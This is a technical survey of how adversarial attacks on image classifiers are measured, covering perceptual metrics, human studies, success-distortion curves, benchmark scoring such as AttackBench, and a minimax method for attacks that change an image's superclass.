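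FID can show whether attacked images look natural as a group, but it can't show that an individual change is hard to see, because the formula doesn't compare each attacked image with its own original. For example, an "attack" that swapped all the shirts in a set with all the sneakers could leave the FID at exactly zero, even though every shirt and sneaker would then have a wrong superclass and anyone who compared the pictures would notice.

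### What people see

Researchers have tested these measures against human judgement mainly by asking people what an image contains or how much worse it looks than the original.

Sharif and colleagues showed 399 participants in the United States 25 small images each and asked them to label each one from a list of ten. One group saw the originals. A second saw attacked images made to stay similar to the originals. A third saw images within about the same distance of the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. The researchers ran a separate study for each norm, including the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels.

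| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Participants | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on similar-looking attacks | Accuracy on misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4–5% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l2 study is the cleanest comparison. Both sets of attacked images were at an l2 distance of exactly 6 from their originals, and the procedures that produced them differed only in whether the search started from an image with high or low SSIM to the original. This difference changed human accuracy by 32 percentage points. For the digits, a team member redrew the images by hand in a photo editor, and participants were still confident in their wrong answers, at 4.19 on a five-point scale.

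These results show that a small norm does not guarantee similarity, but the limits were large. An l∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the common 8/255. An attack that moved every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would have an l2 norm of 1.74, well below the limit of 6. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, but say they might also stop genuine attacks from succeeding.

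A large norm doesn't guarantee a visible change either. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly rotated or shifted photographs that looked similar to the originals, even though the l2 distance was at least 15.83 and some pixels had changed by at least 0.87 of the full range.

For superclass attacks, the accuracies in the table probably understate how well people recognised the superclass. Participants had to give the fine label, so calling a cat a dog counted as an error, although both are animals. Human superclass accuracy on the same images can't be lower than human fine accuracy and may be much higher. Superclass errors should be measured separately because an attack that makes a cat look like a truck to people has changed the picture's content, and a classifier that then predicts "truck" is arguably right.

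Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues for the l∞ norm on similar grounds. Among handwritten digits, he found a 7 and a 9 that were only 3.21 apart in the l2 norm, closer than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. Their l∞ distance was 0.996, almost the maximum. An l∞ limit would prevent an attacker from turning one into the other, while allowing a lot of noise spread over the image.

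*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) found that the l∞ norm was the worst of 18 measures of how visible an attack is. The researchers applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 attacked images. In a controlled laboratory, 18 participants viewed each attacked image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with the measures, which did not include LPIPS.

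| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| l2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| l0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| l∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement between the measure and the human ratings. The linear correlation is calculated after fitting a curve between the two, while the rank correlation depends only on the order of the images.

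Fezza and colleagues conclude that lp norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility. Their figures support this for l∞ but not for l2, which ordered the images better than SSIM and 14 of the other measures. PSNR has exactly the same rank correlation as l2 for a simple reason. For images with N pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(N / ‖η‖₂²),

so for images of equal size it is the l2 norm on a reversed logarithmic scale. The logarithm improves the linear correlation and leaves the order alone. A measure built entirely from the l2 norm therefore beat SSIM on both correlations.

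The l2 norm did well here and badly in the tests by Sharif and colleagues because the two studies produced their images differently. Fezza and colleagues used six attacks designed to fool a network, whereas Sharif and colleagues searched for images that the l2 norm would misjudge. A measure can therefore rank ordinary attacks well and still fail against someone who sets out to exploit it.

The correlations also cover changes ranging from invisible to severe. Ranking a ruined photograph below an almost perfect one is easy, so good performance over that range doesn't show that a measure can find the point at which people first notice a change, which is the point attackers care about most.

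*Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of programs that detect manipulated faces, provides evidence on concentrated changes. Through a website, 775 people gave 39,680 ratings of paired images. Universal perturbations, each designed to work on many images, were visually negligible. Perturbations computed for individual images received lower quality ratings, which the researchers attribute to local, condensed distortions. They warn that root-mean-square error (the l2 norm divided by √N) does not capture this kind of damage. The two kinds of perturbation may also differ in other ways, so the study supports the point about the bright spot but does not isolate the effect of concentration.

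Ratings depend on how a study is run and how its scale is labelled. Participants in the laboratory study knew which image was the original, which makes small differences easier to find. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers had only two seconds to look at each pair. A 4 in the laboratory study meant "perceptible, but not annoying", so an attack that averaged 4 would score well on image quality but fail if it had to be invisible. In practice, a person checking inputs often has no original for comparison. Sharif and colleagues leave whether people can tell attacked images from ordinary ones as a separate question for future studies.

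### How attacks can distort LPIPS

LPIPS measures the distance between two images' internal activations in the same kind of network that adversarial attacks fool. Because an attack changes a classifier's answer by changing these activations, a perturbation that people can barely see may produce a high LPIPS. LPIPS can also be low for a change that people would notice, and an attacker can use its gradient to search for such a change.

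Earlier researchers had fooled LPIPS with attacks aimed at it. In an article for appliedAI, Bezirganyan tested whether ordinary attacks on classifiers distort it too. He wanted to know whether he could use LPIPS to compare lp-limited attacks with Wasserstein attacks. A Wasserstein attack is limited in how much brightness it moves between pixels and how far, so its budget has no direct equivalent in an lp norm.

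The test used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and attacks on the network VGG-16 (given as VGG-11 in one passage of the article). For each photograph, Bezirganyan also made ten "fake adversaries" by adding perturbations computed for other photographs. With PGD at ε = 0.05, the network misclassified 99% of the real adversarial images but only 7.2% of the fakes. The noise was similar in both groups, so a measure of visibility alone should give both groups similar scores.

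When LPIPS used VGG-16, the real adversarial images tended to score higher than the fakes. The gap between the two distributions was 0.181, measured as the average distance scores would have to move to turn one into the other. With AlexNet, the gap was only 0.005, and SqueezeNet gave a similar result. PGD therefore distorted LPIPS mainly when LPIPS used the network under attack, but the Wasserstein attacks produced clear gaps with the other networks too. Bezirganyan concluded that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing Wasserstein attacks with other attacks and that human surveys are still necessary.

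The result for PGD is convincing, but the one for Wasserstein attacks has another possible explanation. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness around within a particular picture, so its perturbation probably follows that picture's edges. Added to a different photograph, the same perturbation may be more or less visible, and LPIPS could be measuring that real difference. Bezirganyan acknowledges in a note that the fakes might not be as imperceptible as the real adversarial images, and the test included no human ratings to check this. LPIPS did work fairly well on the examples he looked at from one Wasserstein attack. Images that scored below about 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while the higher-scoring group had very noticeable changes.

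One remedy is to calculate LPIPS with a network unlike the one under attack, which was enough for PGD. Another is E-LPIPS, or ensembled LPIPS, which applies the same random transformation T to both images, calculates LPIPS and averages over many transformations:

E-LPIPS(x, x′) = average over T of LPIPS(T(x), T(x′))

A perturbation that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels may lose its effect on the features when the image is slightly transformed. To fool the average, an attacker needs a perturbation that works under most of the transformations. This is harder but still possible, because the attacker can optimise against the average. The E-LPIPS paper claims that the metric is more robust than LPIPS and predicts human judgements equally well. Bezirganyan's experiment covered only ordinary LPIPS.

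*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more favourable to LPIPS. It used an LPIPS limit in place of an lp budget, both to attack classifiers and to train them, and concluded that the limit closely approximates the set of changes that people can't perceive. This is compatible with Bezirganyan's result for PGD, because LPIPS can be a good approximation over many kinds of change and still overstate the visibility of attacks on the network it uses.

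### How attack papers from 2026 report visibility

Recent papers often print several measures beside the success rate. *DASH*, from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, describes an attack that combines existing attacks and learns how much weight to give each. Its black-box tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier compare it with four earlier attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
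| Sign Flip | 95.3% | 0.939 | 0.0025 | 57.6 |
| RayS | 94.8% | 0.948 | 0.0109 | 30.1 |
| Square | 89.2% | 0.952 | 0.0160 | 34.5 |
| Sign Hunter | 85.0% | 0.948 | 0.0175 | 34.4 |
| DASH | 97.8% | 0.959 | 0.0107 | 30.1 |

Sign Flip has by far the best LPIPS but the worst SSIM and FID, so it would rank as the least visible attack if only LPIPS were reported and the most visible if only FID were. The DASH researchers claim the best imperceptibility based on SSIM and FID, although RayS matches DASH's FID and Sign Flip's LPIPS is less than a quarter of DASH's.

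DASH also has an advantage on SSIM because it optimises SSIM directly, adding a penalty proportional to 1 − SSIM to the loss term for fooling the classifier. A high SSIM is therefore weaker evidence about what people would see than a good score on a measure that the attack did not optimise. Optimising a measure doesn't always produce the best score on it, though. When the researchers tried LPIPS in the penalty against a robust CIFAR-100 classifier, average success hardly changed, but all three visibility scores got worse, including LPIPS itself, which rose from 0.0139 to 0.0155.

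Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, report FID and LPIPS. Their attack, HAM, uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. "Hierarchical" in their description means that the attack intervenes at successive steps, and it has no connection with superclasses. The following results are for attacks computed on one network, ResNet-50, with success averaged over nine others:

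| Attack | Success rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 11.9% | 57.8 | 0.000 |
| TIM | 39.8% | 82.2 | 0.299 |
| cAdv | 33.1% | 64.3 | 0.159 |
| ACA | 63.9% | 71.2 | 0.725 |
| DiffAttack | 60.4% | 62.9 | 0.237 |
| HAM | 66.6% | 61.9 | 0.197 |

The clean images have an FID of 57.8, so the reference set must contain different images. HAM adds only 4.1 to that figure. An FID published without its clean baseline could reflect the choice of reference images more than the attack. The networks also misclassify 11.9% of clean images, so the success rates include some errors that no attack caused.

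TIM leaves conspicuous noise on the original picture, while ACA can alter the picture's content and still produce a natural-looking image. ACA therefore scores better than TIM on FID, which measures how natural the images look as a group, but worse on LPIPS, which compares each image with its original. Comparing each image with its original is essential for a superclass attack, because an attack that redraws the object may have changed the correct superclass.

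As measured by LPIPS, cAdv changes images less than HAM does on all four networks on which Wang and colleagues computed attacks, although they present HAM as the best attack for both success and visual quality. In the table, cAdv succeeds half as often as HAM, so neither attack is better on both counts.

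## Why a success rate needs a distortion figure

An attack with no limit on its perturbation can reach a 100% success rate by replacing the whole image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, any two Fashion-MNIST images are at most 28 apart in the l2 norm, so a budget of 28 lets an attack replace any image with any other. Much smaller budgets can also allow a replacement, as in Goodfellow's example of a handwritten 7 and 9.

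This fact helps researchers catch faulty attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a checklist that recommends raising the distortion budget until the attack reaches 100% success and checking that success rises along the way. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies such a checklist to a defence called AI-Guardian. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded no more than 30% of the time at an l∞ distortion of 2.0, twice the full range of pixel values. An attacker with that budget can submit any image, so the low figure must come from weak attacks, not a strong defence. A better attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at a budget of 0.25, even though it had to produce one particular label.

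### The success-distortion curve

For an image x with true label y, let m(x) be the smallest distance from x to any image that the classifier puts outside the true superclass:

m(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ∉ S(y).

If the classifier already gets the superclass wrong, m(x) is 0. The best possible attack with budget ε succeeds on x exactly when m(x) ≤ ε, so its success rate over n images is

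F(ε) = (number of images with m(x) ≤ ε) / n.

F is the cumulative distribution function of m, and its plot against ε is the success-distortion curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) define the same curve for fine labels in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* and call it a robustness curve. Other researchers plot 1 − F(ε), the accuracy that remains at each budget.

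The curve starts at the error rate on clean images, which is 2.73% for the superclasses of the clothing classifier. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) counts only images that the classifier gets right before the attack, so its curve starts at zero. For superclasses, the height of this curve at each budget is the fooling ratio ζ. If ζ is published without a budget, readers therefore can't tell how much distortion the attack was allowed.

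The curve of success rate against distortion budget should never fall, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If measured success drops as the budget grows, the attack has missed perturbations it could have used. The plots for AI-Guardian had several such drops.

A minimum-distortion attack estimates m(x) for every image, so one run yields the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack must be run separately for each point.

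### A superclass error never costs less than a fine error

Alkhouri and colleagues state the relation between the two kinds of error as Proposition 1. For a mapped classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the superclass is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the fine label. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any perturbation η that changes the predicted superclass, so that T(k(x + η)) ≠ T(k(x)).
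2. The table T lists exactly one superclass for each fine label. If the fine label had stayed the same, the superclass would have too, so k(x + η) ≠ k(x).
3. Every perturbation that changes the superclass therefore also changes the fine label.
4. A search for the smallest fine perturbation covers all of these candidates and possibly others. Extra candidates can lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, but they cannot raise it.

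The argument also works with true labels in place of the original predictions, because y belongs to S(y), so any label outside S(y) differs from y. It doesn't depend on the norm, and it also holds for LPIPS or 1 − SSIM as long as both searches minimise the same measure.

The proof shows only that fine perturbations are no larger than superclass perturbations, though Alkhouri and colleagues describe them as smaller. The two are equal whenever the nearest wrong label lies in another superclass, as it always does for trousers, dresses and bags in the clothing table.

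They also conclude that hierarchical classifiers are inherently more robust than ordinary ones. For a mapped classifier, the proposition supports a narrower claim, because the network is the same in both cases and only the definition of an error has changed.

The result extends to coarse-to-fine classifiers. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) explains that an attacker who wants any change in the output of such a system needs to fool only one of its component classifiers, so the distortion required is that of the component easiest to fool. If fooling the superclass stage takes a distortion of 3 and fooling the fine stage takes 1, a superclass error requires 3 and a fine error requires 1. If the two values are swapped, both errors require 1, because fooling the superclass stage also produces a wrong fine label.

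### An example with three labels

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, both 0 before the attack. The classifier returns the label with the highest score, and the labels cat and dog form one superclass.

| Label | Score | At (0, 0) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 3) | At (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | x1 − 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Truck | x2 − 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

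The classifier initially predicts "cat". Raising x1 to 1 makes the dog score equal to the cat score, and any further increase changes the label, so a fine error needs a distortion of 1. For a superclass error, truck must score higher than both animal classes. Raising x2 to 3 makes the truck score equal to the cat score and higher than the dog score, so a superclass error needs a distortion of 3. Both distortions are the same in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms.

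An attack can also move the input a distance of more than 3 without changing the superclass. At (5, 0) the distance is 5, but the classifier returns "dog". An untargeted attack may end up there if it keeps moving the input towards the nearest wrong label.

A superclass error can require even more distortion because the new label must outscore every label in the original superclass. If the score for truck were 2x1 − 6, truck would equal cat at x1 = 3, but dog would already have a score of 2. Truck would equal dog only at x1 = 5, so a superclass error would require a distortion of 5. An attack that compared truck with only the true label would stop too early and produce "dog".

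### Fixed budgets and merged superclasses

Proposition 1 leads directly to a statement about fixed budgets. Let m_fine(x) be the smallest distance to a fine error and m_super(x) the smallest distance to a superclass error. Since m_fine(x) ≤ m_super(x) for every image, any image with m_super(x) ≤ ε also has m_fine(x) ≤ ε. Counting the images on each side gives

F_super(ε) ≤ F_fine(ε) for every ε.

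In the three-label example, a budget of 2 is enough for a fine error but not for a superclass error.

The inequality applies to error rates over all images, and it can fail for fooling ratios. Suppose a classifier gives five of ten images the right fine label and the other five a wrong fine label in the right superclass. Suppose also that the best attacks within some budget can't change the fine label of the first five but can move the other five to a wrong superclass. Fine accuracy stays at 50%, so the fine fooling ratio is 0. Superclass accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so ζ is 50%. The two ratios have different denominators because the five images with wrong fine labels count only in the superclass ratio.

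Merging superclasses adds another step. If a new table joins whole superclasses, such as tops and dresses, every error under the new table is also an error under the old one. The same proof then gives

m_fine(x) ≤ m_super(x) ≤ m_merged(x) and F_merged(ε) ≤ F_super(ε) ≤ F_fine(ε).

If a single superclass contained all ten garments, no attack could cause a superclass error at any budget, and the superclass label would carry no information. This is the only exception to the rule that attacks with an unlimited budget always succeed.

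The ordering applies only when one table is a merger of the other. Moving coats from tops to dresses, for instance, is not a merger. After the move, "coat" counts as a wrong label for a shirt but no longer for a dress, so shirts can become easier to attack and dresses harder.

### How averages can flatter an attack

Attack papers often average distortion over successful attacks only. Zhang and colleagues do this because, they argue, distortion is meaningless for a failed attack, and *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the same convention. But the average then excludes the difficult images on which an attack fails.

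Suppose five images have minimum superclass distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. An optimal attack would give these results:

| Budget | Success rate | Average distortion over successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.2 |

At a budget of 2, the average is less than half the average over all five images because it leaves out the three images that need more than 2, on which the attack fails. The attack has not found a smaller perturbation for any of the five.

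Including failures in the average doesn't necessarily help, because the result depends on what the attack returns when it fails. Suppose an attack with a budget of 2 succeeds on two of five images, with distortions of 1 and 2. If it returns an image at the full budget when it fails, the average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.8. If it returns the original image unchanged, the average is (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. σ_p has this problem whenever an attack fails, because it averages relative perturbation over all test images.

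Zhang and colleagues tested the DDN attack on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. DDN shrinks its perturbation after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

| Steps | Success rate | Average l2 distortion over successes | Success with distortion of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 1.68 | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.38 | 32% |

When the attack ran for longer, it succeeded on more images within a distortion of 2. The longer run looks worse by average distortion because its average includes the 71% of images on which the short run failed.

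The median is safer if each failed attack counts as an infinite distortion. For the five images above, the median is 3 at every budget of 3 or more. At a budget of 2, more than half the attacks fail, so there is no finite median. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) follows this practice in its plots of median distortion, which omit the line for any attack that succeeds on fewer than half the images. The median still gives only one point on the curve, the budget at which success reaches 50%.

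### When one attack is better than another

One attack is better than another if it succeeds more often with no more distortion, or equally often with less. The comparison requires the same classifier, images, superclasses and distortion measure, and both attackers should have the same access to the model.

An attack that succeeds on 60% of images within a distortion of 2 is better than one that succeeds on 40% within 3. If the first attack instead needed a distortion of 3 to reach 60%, and the second needed only 2 to reach 40%, these figures alone wouldn't show which was better, because the first might succeed on 50% of images at a distortion of 2, or on none.

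Attacks can be compared on several measures at once. Compared this way, DASH was better than RayS, Square and Sign Hunter in its CIFAR-10 tests, but not better than Sign Flip, because Sign Flip had a lower LPIPS.

One attack has a better success-distortion curve than another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. It can still be worse on some images. Suppose attack A needs distortions of 1 and 3 on two images, and attack B needs 4 and 2. A's curve reaches 50% at a distortion of 1 and 100% at 3, while B's reaches them at 2 and 4. A has the better curve, but B needs less distortion on the second image. An attacker who ran both and kept the smaller perturbation for each image would need only 1 and 2.

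Curves often cross, in which case neither attack is better overall. Risse and colleagues show the same problem for defences. They measured the fine error rates of CIFAR-10 classifiers under PGD attacks at three l∞ budgets, and lower rates are better here:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
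| Wide margins in two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there can be two classifiers whose ranking at every budget in one set is reversed at every budget in the other. Adding a few more budgets to a table therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. They checked 22 conference papers on robustness and found that 12 reported only one budget.

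When two attacks' curves of success rate against distortion cross, researchers should show both curves and say at which budgets each attack does better. If they need a single winner, they should choose the budget before seeing the results, preferably using evidence about how much distortion people notice. An attacker who can use both methods can choose whichever works on each image, which gives a curve at least as high as either one.

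### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) judges individual attacks against this kind of combination. It tested 102 implementations of published attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with every forward or backward pass through the network counting as one query. The benchmark recorded the smallest successful perturbation from each run, even if the attack later moved away from it.

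To compare the two families of attack, Cinà and colleagues ran the fixed-budget attacks at a series of budgets. They doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one budget that was too small and one that was large enough. They then repeatedly tested a value between the two to narrow the gap.

For each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack becomes the best known distance. These distances produce the best known curve, and an attack's score depends on how close it comes to that curve:

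optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A_best)

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known curve reaches zero accuracy. A is the area under the attack's remaining-accuracy curve between 0 and ε₀, and A_best is the same area for the best known curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known distance on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

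The five-image example shows how this avoids the averaging bias. With distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, ε₀ is 6. The area under the remaining-accuracy curve equals the average distance, with each failure counted as 6. A_best is therefore 3.2. An attack that stops at a budget of 2 has an area of (1 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 6)/5 = 4.2 and scores

(6 − 4.2) / (6 − 3.2) = 64%.

Its three failures lower the score, whereas they made its average distortion look better.

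The score has a weakness, because a single difficult image can set ε₀. An attack that needs distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on these images scores 71%. If both this attack and the best one needed 60 instead of 6 on the last image, the score would rise to 98%, although the attack would still exceed the best known distance by 1 on each of the other four. A high score can therefore hide a poor result at the small budgets that matter for imperceptibility.

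The CIFAR-10 results for the l2 norm show how little an unlimited success rate reveals:

| Attack implementation | Success with no distortion limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100% | 92.9% |
| APGD, targeted version | 100% | 92.2% |
| Fast gradient method | 97.6% | 37.9% |
| BB, in the Foolbox library | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| Basic iterative method, in the ART library | 95.7% | 22.6% |

The basic iterative method succeeded more than twice as often as BB but had lower optimality, because it usually needed much larger perturbations. APGD, a variant of PGD, was designed for fixed budgets but came close to the best attack when Cinà and colleagues searched for its smallest successful budget.

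No attack scored 100% in any norm. The top attacks were σ-zero for l0, PDPGD and APGD for l1, DDN for l2, and versions of APGD for l∞. Most of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step, and none used a fixed step size.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. In the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the queries before the search reached small budgets. So a paper that compares a new attack with a poor implementation of an old one can report a large improvement that is mostly due to the poor implementation.

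In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations of attacks that approach the best known curve with a limited number of queries. They chose the combinations using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, on all 13 classifiers in the l1 norm, 12 in l2 and 10 in l∞. They also found that AutoAttack's rankings of defences depended heavily on the distortion budget. Changing the l2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places.

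Both benchmarks count any wrong fine label as a success, so their rankings may not hold for superclass attacks. An attack might often get a shirt classified as a pullover but rarely as a sneaker. The scoring method would work for superclasses if it counted only labels outside S(y) as successes.

### Real attacks and the true minimum

Proposition 1 and the inequalities that follow from it concern the smallest possible perturbations, which real attacks only approximate. Alkhouri and colleagues, for example, replace their exact problem with a linear approximation that a computer can solve quickly. The size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a measured success-distortion curve can lie below the true curve but never above it. The best known curve in AttackBench has the same limitation, and adding a stronger attack later would lower the scores of the existing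 attacks.

A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation can succeed. *GREAT Score* (2023) uses such bounds to estimate robustness over a whole population of images, since the exact value generally cannot be computed. By Proposition 1, a proven lower bound for fine errors is also valid for superclass errors. An upper bound for superclass errors is also valid for fine errors, because any perturbation that causes a superclass error also causes a fine error.

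Measured distances can therefore contradict the proposition without disproving it. Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes a fine error has size 1, and the smallest that causes a superclass error has size 3. If a weak attack finds a fine error at 4 and a stronger attack finds a superclass error at 3.2, the superclass error appears to need less distortion. But the perturbation of size 3.2 also causes a fine error, so researchers can lower the fine distance from 4 to 3.2 by taking the smaller of the two distances for each image.

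The same correction doesn't work for a weak superclass attack. If the true minimum perturbations are 1 for the fine attack and 3 for the superclass attack, but the superclass attack only finds one of 5, the gap appears to be 4 instead of 2. The fine perturbation can't replace the perturbation of 5 because it changes the prediction to "dog", which is still in the correct superclass.

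## Experiments that search for the smallest perturbation

The smallest distance to a superclass error, m(x), is hard to compute. Alkhouri and colleagues describe the exact problem as generally intractable, so they use a linear approximation of it.

### The minimax condition

Let s_i(x) be the classifier's score for label i, and let S be the set of labels in the superclass that the classifier first predicts. To change the superclass, some label j outside S has to beat every label l inside it:

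max over j outside S of [ min over l in S of ( s_j(x + η) − s_l(x + η) ) ] > 0.

The inner part is label j's score minus the highest score in S, and the outer part picks the label outside S for which this difference is largest. Alkhouri and colleagues use costs instead of scores, so the classifier predicts the label with the lowest value. This swaps the maximum and minimum and gives the "minimax" form.

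A network's scores change in complicated ways as the image changes. The attack therefore assumes that each score changes at a constant rate, given by its gradient ∇s_i at the original image. For a chosen outside label j, the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities, one for each label l in S:

η · (∇s_j − ∇s_l) ≥ s_l(x) − s_j(x) + ε_c.

The left side is the predicted increase in j's score relative to l's. The right side is the amount by which j's score currently trails l's, plus a safety margin ε_c. For each outside label, there are four inequalities if the image is a top and only one if it is a trouser. The attack searches for the smallest η that satisfies them all and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

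With the squared l2 norm as the measure of size, this is a convex problem with a single best solution. Alkhouri and colleagues solve it with general-purpose software and with their own version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each ADMM iteration adjusts the perturbation, computes the slack in each inequality, and puts more weight on any inequality the perturbation still violates.

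### Which outside label to aim for

The outside label with the highest score doesn't always need the smallest perturbation. Suppose a classifier scores an image 9 for shirt, 6 for dress and 1 for bag, and ignore the other tops. Dress is 3 points behind shirt and bag is 8 behind. But if dress gains 2 points on shirt per unit of l2 distance while bag gains 8, dress needs a distance of 1.5 and bag only 1.

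Alkhouri and colleagues tried four ways of handling this choice:

- **Every label.** Solve a separate problem for each outside label and keep the smallest perturbation that really changes the superclass.
- **Shortlist.** First run an ordinary fine attack, and keep its perturbation if it happens to change the superclass and is small enough. Otherwise, solve separate problems for the three highest-scoring outside labels, stopping early if one gives a small enough perturbation.
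- **Joint shortlist.** Solve a single problem in which all three of those labels must beat every label in S.
- **Nearest label.** Solve a single problem for the highest-scoring outside label.

Trying every label would find the smallest perturbation if each label's problem were exact, because that perturbation must make some label outside the superclass win, so it is a candidate in that label's problem. The linear approximation removes this guarantee. The joint shortlist imposes stricter conditions than the attack needs, since one winning label is enough, so its solution can't be smaller than the nearest label's.

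To see how often the shortcuts miss the smallest perturbation, Alkhouri and colleagues tried every outside label on 1,000 clothing images and recorded which label gave the smallest one. The nearest label was best for 788 images, another label on the shortlist for 176, and a label off the shortlist for 36. A clothing image has between six and nine outside labels, so a label chosen at random would be best about 14% of the time.

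The four methods gave these results on the clothing images with the regular ADMM solver and with a version that stops early. ζ is the superclass fooling ratio, and σ_2 is the average relative perturbation in the l2 norm.

| Method | ζ, regular | σ_2, regular | Run time, regular | ζ, early stop | σ_2, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 96.19% | 16.08% | 427 s | 96.71% | 12.29% |
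| Shortlist | 95.58% | 12.99% | 71 s | 98.69% | 10.98% |
| Joint shortlist | 90.13% | 24.89% | 73 s | 92.18% | 21.57% |
| Nearest label | 90.13% | 15.99% | 69 s | 92.49% | 12.52% |

Trying every label took about six times as long as trying only the nearest, which roughly matches the average of 7.2 outside labels per image. Perturbations were by far the largest with the joint shortlist, as expected from the argument above.

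In the table, the shortlist had a lower σ_2 than trying every label with both solvers, and a higher ζ with the early-stopping solver. This contradicts Alkhouri and colleagues' statement that trying every label always gives the best fooling ratio and the least perceptible perturbations. The likely reason is the shortlist's first step, an ordinary fine attack. On this classifier, such attacks needed a σ_2 of only 6% or 7%, and about two in five changed the superclass by accident. If the shortlist kept a perturbation of 6.4% for 42% of images and needed 16.1% for the rest, its average would be 12.0%, close to the 12.99% in the table.

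### How far the results are from the minimum

The safety margin ε_c makes the perturbations larger than they need to be. In theory it can be arbitrarily small, but Alkhouri and colleagues set it to 10 for the clothing images. In the shirt example, this means the dress score has to gain 13 points on the shirt score instead of 3, which raises the required distance from 1.5 to 6.5. Those scores are invented, so the real effect may be smaller.

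The attack calculates its gradients only once, at the original image, so its predicted scores become less accurate as the image changes. The margin makes the attack aim well past the boundary, so the superclass is more likely to change despite these errors. DeepFool deals with the same problem by recalculating the gradients after each step, which lets it stop close to the boundary.

Results from the early-stopping solver suggest that the margin was larger than most images needed. This solver checks the real classifier after every update and stops once the superclass has changed and the perturbation is below a set size. For the nearest-label method, it reduced σ_2 from 15.99% to 12.52% and raised ζ slightly.

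The other sign is that the general-purpose software gave a different σ_2 for the nearest label (18.77%) than the regular ADMM solver. The problem has only one solution, so the two should agree. The ADMM solver ran for only ten rounds on each image, so it had probably not finished. Its perturbations were smaller than the software's and fooled the classifier almost as often (90.13% against 91.02%).

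All of these sizes are therefore loose upper bounds on m(x). Shrinking each successful perturbation until just before the superclass changes back would tighten these bounds and take only a few extra runs of the classifier per image.

### The clothing experiment

The main experiment compares superclass attacks with ordinary fine attacks on the same classifier. Alkhouri and colleagues trained a small network, with about 62,000 adjustable parameters, on Fashion-MNIST. Its clean accuracies were 90.09% for fine labels and 97.27% for superclasses. The attacks had white-box access, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials:

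| Attack | Target | Fine accuracy after | Superclass accuracy after | ζ | σ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Fine label | 0% | 56.47% | 41.95% | 6.43% |
| PGD, l2 version | Fine label | 0.11% | 59.91% | 40.1% | 7.23% |
| Shortlist | Superclass | 3.72% | 4.08% | 95.81% | 13.09% |
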